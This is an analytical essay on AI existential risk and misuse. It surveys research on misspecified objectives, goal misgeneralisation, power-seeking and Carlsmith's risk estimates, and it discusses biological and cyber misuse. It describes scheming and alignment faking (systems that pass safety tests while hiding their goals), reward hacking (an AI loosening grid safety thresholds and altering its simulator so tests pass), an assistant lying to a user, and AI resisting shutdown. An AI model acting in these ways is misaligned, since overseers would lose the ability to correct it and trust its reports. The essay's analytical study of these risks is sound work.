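The equal split is best for the town. Cutting water from 0.2 units to 0.01 raises the system's score by only 0.03 but lowers residents' welfare by almost 3. The town is safer with a worse planner, which would probably never find that last improvement in the score.

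Early results can also mislead. If the town had started with 1 unit of housing, 1 of roads and 10 of water, its value would have been 2.30, and the same system would have raised it to 4.16 before starting to destroy it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found this pattern in their own example, a system that recommends online content. People care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the designers put only the first two into the objective. Overall value rises, levels off and then drops quickly. In the model, it eventually turns negative whichever two of the four attributes the designers choose.

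Omitting a good from the objective is catastrophic only if that good is indispensable. In the square-root version, the system takes away all the water, but the value falls only from 6 to 4.90, a loss residents can live with. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the loss is unlimited for every incomplete objective only under two conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either physically impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low before it reaches a floor. Food, breathable air and people's ability to correct the machine plausibly meet these conditions, but many other things do not. A real system must also be able to affect the omitted good, and software that schedules warehouse deliveries has little influence over the air.

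The model also contains two remedies. People end up better off if the machine leaves every attribute the objective omits unchanged, although no one knows how to ensure this when the list of such attributes is long and unknown. People can also revise the objective as they go, which works if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world no faster than they can react, and does not interfere with the revisions. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) similarly argues that fixed objectives will become untenable as AI moves into the real world, and proposes machines that remain uncertain about what people want.

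### A wrong goal from a correct reward

A trained system may not even pursue the objective its designers wrote down. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent got 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else, which is what the designers wanted to reward. But in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent avoided the obstacles as skilfully as before, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, and no correction to the reward could have prevented it.

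Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels did greatly improve the results, and *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned to pursue the coin in altered levels without receiving any reward there. Both fixes are encouraging, but in a game like this the researchers know which feature to vary. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, point out that countless features never vary in real training data, such as the absence of a world war or the low price of clean water in rich countries. Designers would have to guess which of these would wrongly become part of a system's goal.

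A competent system with the wrong goal can do worse than one that breaks. Shah, Varma and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. It got stuck and did little when they flipped its view upside down, but when they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed faithfully and kept losing points, although it could see its score. In another experiment, an agent earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly as fewer remained. Once it had become good at chopping, it usually cleared the whole forest before it learned restraint. In a version where a cleared forest could not grow back, it had no chance to learn restraint afterwards.

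When a language model misbehaves, it can be hard to tell whether the cause is a badly specified objective or goal misgeneralisation. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human ratings, gave detailed advice on how to shoplift. Shah, Varma and colleagues suspected goal misgeneralisation, because most of the training questions had probably been harmless, so that an informative answer was the right one. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they might have preferred the shoplifting advice. In that case the fault lay in the ratings, and better ratings would fix it, whereas goal misgeneralisation would require broader training. It is also unclear how common goal misgeneralisation is outside the laboratory, since the researchers designed many of their examples to produce it.

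### Losing control by meeting targets

Either failure could be gradual. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a gradual version in part one of *What failure looks like* (2019), the source of the scenario about easily measured goals in the 2020 survey. Trial and error works well for persuading someone to vote for a candidate, because the result is easy to measure, but badly for helping that person decide whether the candidate deserves the vote. Human institutions already pursue easily measured goals more effectively than other goals, and machine learning widens this gap by making it much easier to search for strategies that hit a measurable target.

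In Christiano's story, companies use AI to raise profits, eventually by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce complaints and increase people's sense of security, eventually by hiding their failures and suppressing the complaints. For a while people notice the problems and improve the measures. Then the system becomes too complex for unaided human reasoning, so people automate its correction, and the automated correction also pursues something easy to measure. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Many people really are getting richer, so informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. By the end, people have lost any real ability to steer society, which would make this an existential catastrophe even if nobody had died.

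Readers disagreed about how stable the gradual stage would be. In the comments under the essay, Carl Shulman argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the manipulation. If they had already lost the power to do that, he expected a near-total loss of control to follow quickly. Shulman also doubted that a system trained to produce good-looking results would stay harmless, because it might find tampering with the cameras easier than improving the world. Christiano replied that most ways of corrupting sensors pass through stages that a weaker AI could recognise and penalise. He thought a badly specified objective alone would probably not lead AI systems to kill people, at least in the short term. In his view, anyone worried about AI killing everyone should worry about goals that systems learn wrongly in training. He also thought people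 would more likely than not solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Systems that know what people mean

Language models pose a problem for this whole argument. A current chatbot can explain that someone who asks for shorter hospital queues does not want the staff to turn patients away. Unlike the boat-racing agent, which had no concept of a race, a language model is trained on a vast amount of text about what people want and why. Greater capability should improve this understanding, so it might close the gap between the instruction and the intention instead of increasing the resulting loss.

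The usual reply is that a system can know what people want without acting on it. Shah, Varma and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to schedule a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. Once the pandemic starts, the assistant knows she would prefer a video call, but it still tries to book a restaurant because its training never distinguished meeting where she prefers from meeting in restaurants. It even tells her, falsely, that vaccinated people cannot catch the virus, and its understanding of her makes it more persuasive.

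Shah, Varma and colleagues also describe a system like the earlier coding example, which came to pursue getting changes live instead of writing good code, but this one hacks into banks and bribes people to approve its work. They call the story quite implausible as written but know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

These examples show that understanding is not enough, but they don't show that training will usually produce the wrong goal, so the objection still has some force. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that bring reward more often. For an agent that starts with only the pixels on a screen, "go right" may well be simpler than "get the coin". But a language model already has a detailed notion of helpfulness before reward training begins, so the intended goal may not be harder to learn than a proxy.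 Designers can also use a model's understanding directly, by having it grade answers against written principles. The trained system is then rewarded for whatever the grader approves, so if the grader makes mistakes, a system that exploits them will score higher than one that does what people meant.

### The argument for present training methods

In 2016 Clark and Amodei suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. Companies now train their models on large amounts of it. Marklund and colleagues argue that this does not solve the problem, because a reward learned from people's choices, or from a written constitution, is still a proxy for what the designers want. Their argument applies to "consequentialist" objectives, which score outcomes, but not to objectives that score actions directly, for example by how closely they match what a person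 did. But developers have a strong reason to score outcomes, since they could then reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it themselves.

Even a small error in such a reward can matter. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a proxy that gives a little reward for a step that is useful only because it leads to the real goal. To illustrate the paper's setup with invented numbers, suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points, but it then takes about 1,000 moves to get another chance. The agent averages roughly 0.1 points per move. If the proxy also gives 5 points for every move spent at the halfway stage, the agent scores 50 times higher by staying there forever. A person rating half-finished work could easily introduce this error, because a promising position looks good. If the halfway stage consists of holding money or influence, the result is power-seeking.

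Marklund and colleagues also try to calculate how much designers would have to tell a very capable system to make it safe. They call a result catastrophic if it falls well below what people would have had with no useful AI at all. In the simplest version of their model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, a share s of outcomes is safe, and any given outcome turns out to be attainable with probability p. If the system is to end in a safe outcome with probability v, its objective must contain at least

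(1/p) × [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))]

bits of information about what the designers want. The expression in square brackets measures how hard it is to pick out one safe outcome. The factor 1/p arises because the designers do not know which outcomes will be attainable, so they have to cover a great many in advance.

Marklund and colleagues apply the general result to an AI system that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. Protective shutdowns cause most outages, so the system loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so its code still passes. Designers could forbid both tricks once they had thought of them, but there are too many possible tricks to list. Describing one complete course of events might take terabytes, and a sufficient plan might need millions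 or billions of such descriptions, so they conclude that a safe objective would require a prohibitive amount of information.

That conclusion depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a billion is attainable, and the system must end up safe half the time, the formula gives about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which a company could supply. With the other two numbers unchanged, the total reaches a million terabytes only if safe outcomes are so rare that picking one out takes gigabytes of information.

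The calculation also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and analyse a case in which outcomes within each cluster have the same value. They argue that the requirement would probably stay just as large, but this case still assumes that learning the value of one cluster gives no information about the others. People who trust language models to grasp human intentions would reject this assumption, because they think human writing contains patterns in people's values that carry over to new situations.

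In the same model, weaker optimisation can be beneficial: under fairly mild conditions, some imperfect objective makes a system more useful than having no AI, provided that the system stays close enough to harmless starting behaviour. Developers already do something similar when they penalise a language model for drifting far from its original version or stop its training early. Both methods limit what the system can achieve, so a developer in a hurry has a reason to relax them. Marklund and colleagues leave open how far their result applies to systems whose training has ended before release. Such a system no longer explicitly optimises a reward, so it would be dangerous in the way they describe only if it had learned to behave as though it did.

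## Why capable systems might seek power

An AI system that has learned to pursue a goal may seek whatever would help it reach that goal, such as money, computing power or staying switched on. Nobody would have to train it to want these things. Most fears of an AI takeover rest on this idea. A badly specified objective can cause harm as a side effect, as when the town's planning system used up the water without opposing anyone, but a system that seeks power would work against the people trying to correct it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread.

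### Different goals, similar means

In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), an early statement of the argument, computer scientist Stephen Omohundro claimed that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves and stop others from altering their goals. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), he illustrated self-protection with a robot built to play good chess. If the robot can recognize that it can't play while it is off, it should try to keep people from turning it off, even if it has no fear of death.

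Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), which defends two claims. One, the orthogonality thesis, holds that how intelligent a system is places almost no limit in principle on what its final goal could be. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end. A system could be highly intelligent in this sense and have no goal except to count the grains of sand on a beach. Carlsmith gives the example of a program that tries to lose at chess. Making it smarter would make it better at losing and would not change its goal to winning.

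The orthogonality thesis is only about which goals an intelligent system could have, not which it is likely to have. Carlsmith notes that intelligence and certain goals might still go together in practice.

Bostrom's other claim, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. An agent has a reason to keep its goals because a future version with different goals would no longer work towards the present ones. Bostrom considers keeping its goals even more basic than survival for a software agent, which can copy itself and may not need any particular copy to keep running.

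Even an agent with a modest goal could seek a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to count them again and again, since each check would make it slightly more certain that it had succeeded. If gathering more resources has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop.

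Bostrom says that agents that can't easily gather and use resources may find expansion not worth the effort, and that rivals of similar power affect an agent's incentives in ways nobody fully understands. His argument is therefore strongest for a single system with no serious opposition, and weaker for a software agent that works alongside many others and depends on people for its electricity.

### A fork with four end states

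Some AI researchers objected that the idea of machines seeking power merely projects human ambition onto them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) answered mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied simple worlds with a fixed set of states, each of which gives some reward, and agents that follow the best possible strategy for collecting it.

In a simplified version of their setting, an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to an end state where it is shut down for good. The right path leads to a hall from which it can choose any of three other end states. The agent stays in whichever end state it reaches and receives that state's reward forever. Suppose all four rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each end state then has a one-in-four chance of having the highest reward, so the best one is on the right three times in four,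 and an agent that plans perfectly will avoid shutdown equally often. With n end states on the right, it will avoid shutdown in n/(n + 1) of cases.

Turner and colleagues counted the ways rewards can be rearranged, so their theorem doesn't need random draws. Any four different rewards, say 9, 4, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and the 9 falls on shutdown in only six of them. They proved that if one branch contains a copy of everything the other offers, at least half of the rearrangements that favour one branch over the other favour the larger one. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raised the figure to at least three-quarters for a small world much like this one, and suggested that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

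Power here means how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect 0.5 per step, while an agent that can choose the better of two states can expect about 0.67. More options therefore mean more power, but the definition does not refer to power over people.

The theorem makes demanding assumptions, including that the agent behaves optimally in a finite world it can observe completely. For the result about shutdown, the agent must also weight distant rewards as heavily as immediate ones. An agent that valued only its next reward would be as likely to go left as right. The count also gives every rearrangement equal weight, although developers do not choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, and that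 learned strategies in complex environments are rarely optimal. A trained network may not pursue its reward at all, as the agent that ran past the coin showed. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, extends the theory towards learned behaviour, but the original theorem describes ideal agents and can't be used to predict how trained ones will behave.

Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else. They said they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower other agents.

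Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a problem with counting states. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large group of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it can only do harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland had four end states in the example above, the best of the seven end states would be in Dreamland four times in seven, so most agents would choose to enter it. Either developers could therefore make AI safe by adding pointless states to shutdown, or a sophisticated agent would see that these states are all much the same, in which case we could predict little about its behavior from the number of states.

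This is a good objection to the theorem, but it weakens Omohundro's argument much less, because that argument never relied on counting. A chess robot would avoid both Dreamland and being switched off because it couldn't play chess in either case.

### Good behaviour as a strategy

Even if a misaligned system would gain from more power, people might not see it try to get any. Bostrom argues that it might cooperate for as long as cooperation serves its goal. He imagines a system whose goal is to calculate as many decimals of pi as possible. While it depends on people, being helpful may be the best way to get computing time. Once it predicts that destroying humanity would yield more decimals than cooperating, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. Grey and Segerie use the term for systems that appear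 aligned in training and reveal other priorities once they are deployed and capable enough.

On this account, good behaviour is weak evidence of good goals. As an invented example, suppose developers think that one in ten systems like theirs is scheming, that an honest system always passes their safety test, and that a schemer fails it one time in five. A pass then lowers the chance that the system is scheming from 10% to about 8%. Passing more tests of the same kind may also reassure developers less than they would like, particularly if a schemer that passes one would pass them all.

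Scheming could arise in training without anyone intending it. Training would first have to give the system a goal that differs from the intended one and extends beyond the current task, because a system whose goal covers only its present answer gains nothing from being deployed later. The system would also have to recognise that it is in training and understand that training changes systems that perform badly. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's argument as separate claims, lists this awareness as its own precondition. Such a system has the reason Bostrom describes for protecting its goal. Training would alter the goal if the system acted on it openly, but the system can preserve the goal by doing what the trainers want and scoring well. Because training rewards depend only on behaviour, the schemer is rewarded as much as an honest system.

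Whether a system pretends to be aligned depends partly on whether it acquires its goals before it understands its situation. If it acquires the intended goal first, it has no reason to pretend, and trainers can correct a bad goal that shows in its behavior early. Carlsmith calls pretended alignment "a fairly specific behavior" that requires a particular pattern of incentives and must also go undetected. He is unsure how common it would be, especially with developers watching for it, and he thinks strong selection against visible power-seeking might help a lot. Such selection might also teach a system to hide its power-seeking, and theory alone can't determine which effect would be larger. Researchers have since tried to provoke scheming in controlled tests.

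Carlsmith points out that a schemer with long-term goals might keep behaving well for years after its release, until the balance of risk and reward changed.

### Many systems and no mastermind

In part two of *What failure looks like*, Christiano described training as a search through a huge number of possible ways of behaving, which keeps whatever performs well. Some of the systems this search could find would seek influence, either for its own sake or for some other end. They would perform well because doing good work is a good way to gain influence. Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce such systems. One reason for concern was that many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the goal the designers intended is a narrow target.

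In this story, many influence-seeking systems, rather than a single one, come to run companies, infrastructure and parts of government. They mostly do their jobs. People notice some failures and fix them, but the fixes also select for systems that cause no visible trouble. Then a shock hits, such as a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack. A few systems stop cooperating because they no longer expect to benefit from good behaviour. That makes the crisis worse and gives the other systems less reason to cooperate, so the failures spread. By then people depend so heavily on automation that they can't switch it off and carry on.

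Bostrom's argument is most persuasive for a system without rivals. Christiano's doesn't require such a system, and the failure he describes is possible partly because there are many AI systems. But his argument depends on influence-seeking being common enough among the systems that matter, because if only a few of them had bad goals, the rest could help contain the damage.

### Carlsmith's calculation

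Carlsmith broke the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion. They plan using a model of the world and understand what power over people would let them do.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
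| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building ones that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
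| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result was about 5% when Carlsmith published it in April 2021. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

If the chance that alignment is much harder goes from 40% to 80%, the total doubles to 10.3%. Doubling the chance of full disempowerment has the same effect, and doubling both gives about 21%. The other premises can't double because they are already above 50%, and making any one of them certain would raise the total to 8% at most. Most of the room for disagreement is therefore about how hard alignment is and whether people could stop a disaster that had already begun.

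Carlsmith thinks people might contain many early failures and learn from them. Companies could recall products, and governments could ban some kinds of system. As precedents, he cites the United States cutting back on nuclear power after accidents and the general refusal to clone people. But correction might fail if capabilities grew very quickly, or if safe systems cost more or did less than risky ones, so that careful developers fell behind. He also thinks a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, falls far short of losing control of the world.

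Carlsmith put little weight on the exact total, which ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for every premise. He also mentioned that most of the people he discusses these questions with are friends and colleagues who already worry about them.

### Whether many steps make the answer too low

Multiplying a long list of probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone who gives each premise 90% because they are reluctant to go higher will get a joint probability of 73% for three premises and 35% for ten, even if both lists describe the same event. People also find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if the earlier premises were true. Someone in a world where AI systems had already grabbed power and done a trillion dollars of damage might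 give much more than 40% to the next step. A catastrophe could also happen by a route that skips one of the steps.

Carlsmith accepts these dangers and says his number is a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070. He would add a percentage point or two for routes that do not fit the premises. But some events require many things to go wrong, and an argument with fewer steps can hide how many. As a check, he reduced his argument to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He admits this is a weak test, since by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. A stronger test would give the long and short versions to different people who had seen neither.

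### The case for near-certainty

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, consider estimates like Carlsmith's far too low. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses anything like today's methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at essentially every mental task.

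Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour looks right. They do not write its goals directly or understand what the numbers do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced creatures that love sweet food and invented sweeteners with no calories. They expect AI systems to end up with preferences just as far from what training rewarded, and very few possible preferences are best satisfied by a world full of free and healthy people. They argue that a superintelligence would use the resources people need to live and would win any conflict. The first real test of methods that worked on weaker systems would be on a system strong enough to kill everyone, so developers could not learn from a failure. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international halt.

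Their claim is conditional on someone building superintelligence, so it is not a forecast for a particular year. In terms of Carlsmith's table, they are nearly certain about the difficulty of alignment, the damage and the loss of control. Setting those three to 100% and keeping his other numbers gives a product of 49%, and nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether anyone builds such systems by 2070.

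The argument relies heavily on an imperfect comparison with evolution. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced humans, whereas people control much of the process that produces AI. Developers can examine a system during training, change the data and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that this control reaches only the behaviour developers can see in systems too weak to defeat humanity. But near-certainty would be justified only if this control failed almost every time, even though people will have had help from AI systems nearly as capable as the one being trained.

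### From useful power to taking over

Thorstad's main complaint is that the usual arguments skip steps. He separates three claims that writers often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue it, and that many would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third. Agents have several goals, and an action that serves one may be unacceptable given another. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

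A slightly misaligned system, such as one that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea, would have no reason to take over the world. Thorstad argues that the system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or want something else so much that it outweighed everything people would lose. He finds no existing example of a badly specified reward or a misgeneralised goal that comes close to this degree of misalignment.

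*Instrumental Divergence*, by Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, disputes the list of shared intermediate goals. According to Thorstad, Gallow shows that a few constraints on what artificial agents might want leave far fewer convergent goals than Bostrom proposed. Gallow does find that agents tend to preserve their options, but disempowering people might reduce those options, for instance by leaving an agent with fewer others to interact with. He concludes that nobody can show that agents will seek power in a dangerous sense without assuming more about what they want.

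Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, accepts part of this criticism. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but says it may predict little, because without knowing an agent's goals one can't always tell which of its options gives it more power. The claim becomes more predictive for an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. A bank robber, for example, gains some money but gives up safety, reputation and goodwill, while an agent in control of everything would have little left to trade away. That agent would still need a reason to disregard any scruples it had, so Tarsney's point answers Gallow better than Thorstad.

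Carlsmith's version also assumes less than Thorstad suggests. It requires only that some deployed systems seek power and that their combined efforts end human control. Each system might want much less than to rule the world. A system might even have learned never to harm anyone directly and still gain influence by selling useful goods and services. That makes the argument harder to dismiss by appealing to ordinary decency, since most decent people see nothing wrong with getting rich. But this scenario also leaves more time to notice the problem and more systems that might help correct it.

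### Goals learned from people

The deepest disagreement is about where an AI system's goals come from. If they were drawn at random from all possible goals, hardly any would be compatible with humanity's survival. Critics reply that the goals are far from random, because developers train language models on human writing and then on human judgements. Thorstad gives the example of seeing an old lady waiting to cross the street. He could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and most ways of rearranging his values would favour a crime. Yet he did not narrowly escape becoming a criminal, because his upbringing pushed him strongly away from crime, and adding more crimes to the list would not have changed that.

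Thorstad also tried a version of Russell's best-known example on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. He told it to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give tumours to every living person to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This fits the view that language models understand what people mean, but it is weak evidence about what a model would do with real power, because a scheming system would give the same answer.

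Human data may not be as reassuring as it sounds, because people wrote it and many people seek power. Carlsmith remarks that the atrocities committed by intelligent, strategic humans offer no comfort to anyone who expects intelligence to bring kindness. The case for concern also doesn't require a system's goals to be drawn at random. Training can rule out an enormous number of goals and, as in the coin game, still leave more than one. The remaining goals might lead to different behaviour only when a system could get away with taking control. Neither orthogonality nor the theorem addresses whether the intended goal is the most likely of these, which depends on how training works. Developers can test this only indirectly, because they can't safely give a system a real chance to take over.

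## How deliberate misuse could reach catastrophic scale

An AI system that obeys every instruction could still help cause a catastrophe if its user wants one. The risk of misuse therefore depends on how many people would try to kill on a very large scale and what has stopped them so far, not on the unsettled question of where an AI system's goals come from.

### The ability and the wish

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines physicists in the 1930s finding a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In reality, a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. If bombs had been that easy to make, Bostrom expects people would have destroyed many cities, out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity about what would happen. He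 uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the very few people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Hardly any of them now have the means.

AI could make catastrophic misuse more likely without making anyone more malicious, by increasing the number of people able to attempt it. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten million would try to cause mass death if they could. If 10,000 people are able to make a serious attempt, the expected number of attempts is 0.001. If AI raises the number of able people to 100 million, the expected number is 10. Even halving the share of willing people would then do little to prevent an attempt. It would leave five expected attempts, and if people act independently, the chance of at least one would fall only from 99.995% to 99.3%.

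The example assumes that skilled and unskilled people are equally willing to cause mass harm. Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), suggests that ability and willingness may be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate, a disciplined personality and a promising career to lose. There are exceptions, such as Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. But if specialists are generally less willing than other people, giving everyone else their abilities adds even more risk than the example implies. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he has a commercial interest in how people see both the danger and his company's safeguards.

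The more damage one attack can do, the fewer people need the ability to carry it out for the result to be catastrophic. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people need a year to build a weapon. If the weapon is a small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it is a pathogen that can kill billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably collapse within a few years. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether any technology will make such devastation this likely, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none will.

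The economist Robin Hanson was more sceptical. Many people in technology claimed that small groups could do more and more damage with germs, bombs or hacking, but he wrote in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that he had yet to see a data series showing this. The lack of such data is a good reason to doubt that the danger has been rising steadily. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if AI removed an existing barrier, since the earlier record would look the same either way.

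### From intent to harm

To succeed, a person who intends mass harm has to plan the attack, obtain materials, have the practical skill to make the weapon work, and release it without being stopped. The chance of success is therefore the product of the chances at each step. The table uses invented numbers for an untrained person who makes a serious attempt.

| Step | No AI | AI helps with planning | AI also helps with practical skill | Same AI help, but materials are harder to get |
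|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Materials | 20% | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| Practical skill | 2% | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| Release | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Whole chain | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Expected successes in 10 attempts | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

Perfect help with planning makes an attempt ten times as likely to succeed, but success is still rare because only one attempt in five gets the materials and only one in fifty of those succeeds in the laboratory. Help with practical skill raises the chance another tenfold, and a control on materials cancels that gain even though the AI model is as helpful as before. A model can therefore know a great deal about biology but add little risk unless it helps with the laboratory work, where nearly everyone used to fail.

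Defenders can also intervene at several points in the chain. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* (2026), RAND, a policy research organisation, considers no single safeguard sufficient and recommends combining limits on access to AI tools, screening of materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence. If these safeguards fail independently, they can together stop most attempts even though each is imperfect. But their failures may not be independent, because a capable AI model that helps someone past one safeguard could also help with the next.

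### Why biology and cyber operations come first

Biological weapons can do damage out of proportion to the effort behind them, because a contagious agent copies itself. A chemical weapon harms only the people it reaches, so killing more people takes more of it. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material over a limited area. A nuclear bomb is destructive enough to cause a catastrophe, but it requires fissile material, which a chatbot can't supply. Bostrom notes that al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, both sought nuclear and biological weapons, but the subway attack used a nerve agent and killed fewer than 20 people.

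Cyber operations get attention for a different reason, which is that the attack takes place in software, where AI systems already work. Attackers need almost no physical materials, and a model may be able to carry out much of the attack itself. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* reviews eight weapons technologies and places only biological weapons and cyberattacks in the near-term group, because AI can help with them largely through software and they are comparatively easy to spread. It places advanced nuclear arms in the long-term group. Martin bases his scores for the wider scenarios on what he calls initial intuition, so his reasons are more useful than his ranking.

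Amodei thinks cyberattacks are much less likely than biological attacks to cause deaths, and certainly not on the same scale. To kill many people, a cyberattack would have to disable something people can't live without for long, such as power or water over a large area, and keep it disabled while engineers tried to restore it. Causing an existential catastrophe is harder still, even with biology, because a pathogen would have to kill almost everyone or leave survivors who could never rebuild. The most extreme case Amodei discusses is mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that natural defences might be unable to break down. Scientists warned about mirror life in 2024, but it is far beyond what anyone can make today.

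### Skill, materials and public information

Sceptics argue that much of the information needed for biological misuse is already public, that laboratory work takes practical skill, and that materials are hard to get. Experts cited in Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发* (2026), which relays a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC, think AI does not yet let ordinary people make biological weapons easily. One distinguishes having the recipe from being able to carry it out.

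The objection that the information is already public is strongest if AI only repeats what a search engine would find. Amodei replies that some key steps and much practical know-how were never available through search. He is more worried about a model that guides someone through a long process over weeks or months and troubleshoots problems, as technical support does with a broken computer. If he is right, the number of dangerous facts a model can recite is a poor measure of its uplift, meaning how much it raises a person's chance of completing the task.

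The skill barrier is harder to assess because "tacit knowledge", know-how that is hard to write down, covers very different skills. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, who work with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that people can learn basic laboratory techniques within weeks, while learning to judge how to fix an unfamiliar failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but think a dangerous outcome may not require it.

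American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, a rate that would produce more than 2.6 million graduates in 20 years. Many people therefore already have the basic skills, yet none of them has caused mass death with a pathogen. But if one person in ten million were willing to do so, 2.6 million graduates would include only about 0.26 such people, so we can't tell from this record whether another step would have stopped someone who tried. If a lack of expert judgement stops most people, an AI model that taught basic skills would add less risk than one that supplied that judgement. Controlled trials can test which kind of help models give. However, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models in one 2025 trial often gave wrong advice, so the trial's results may not hold for later models.

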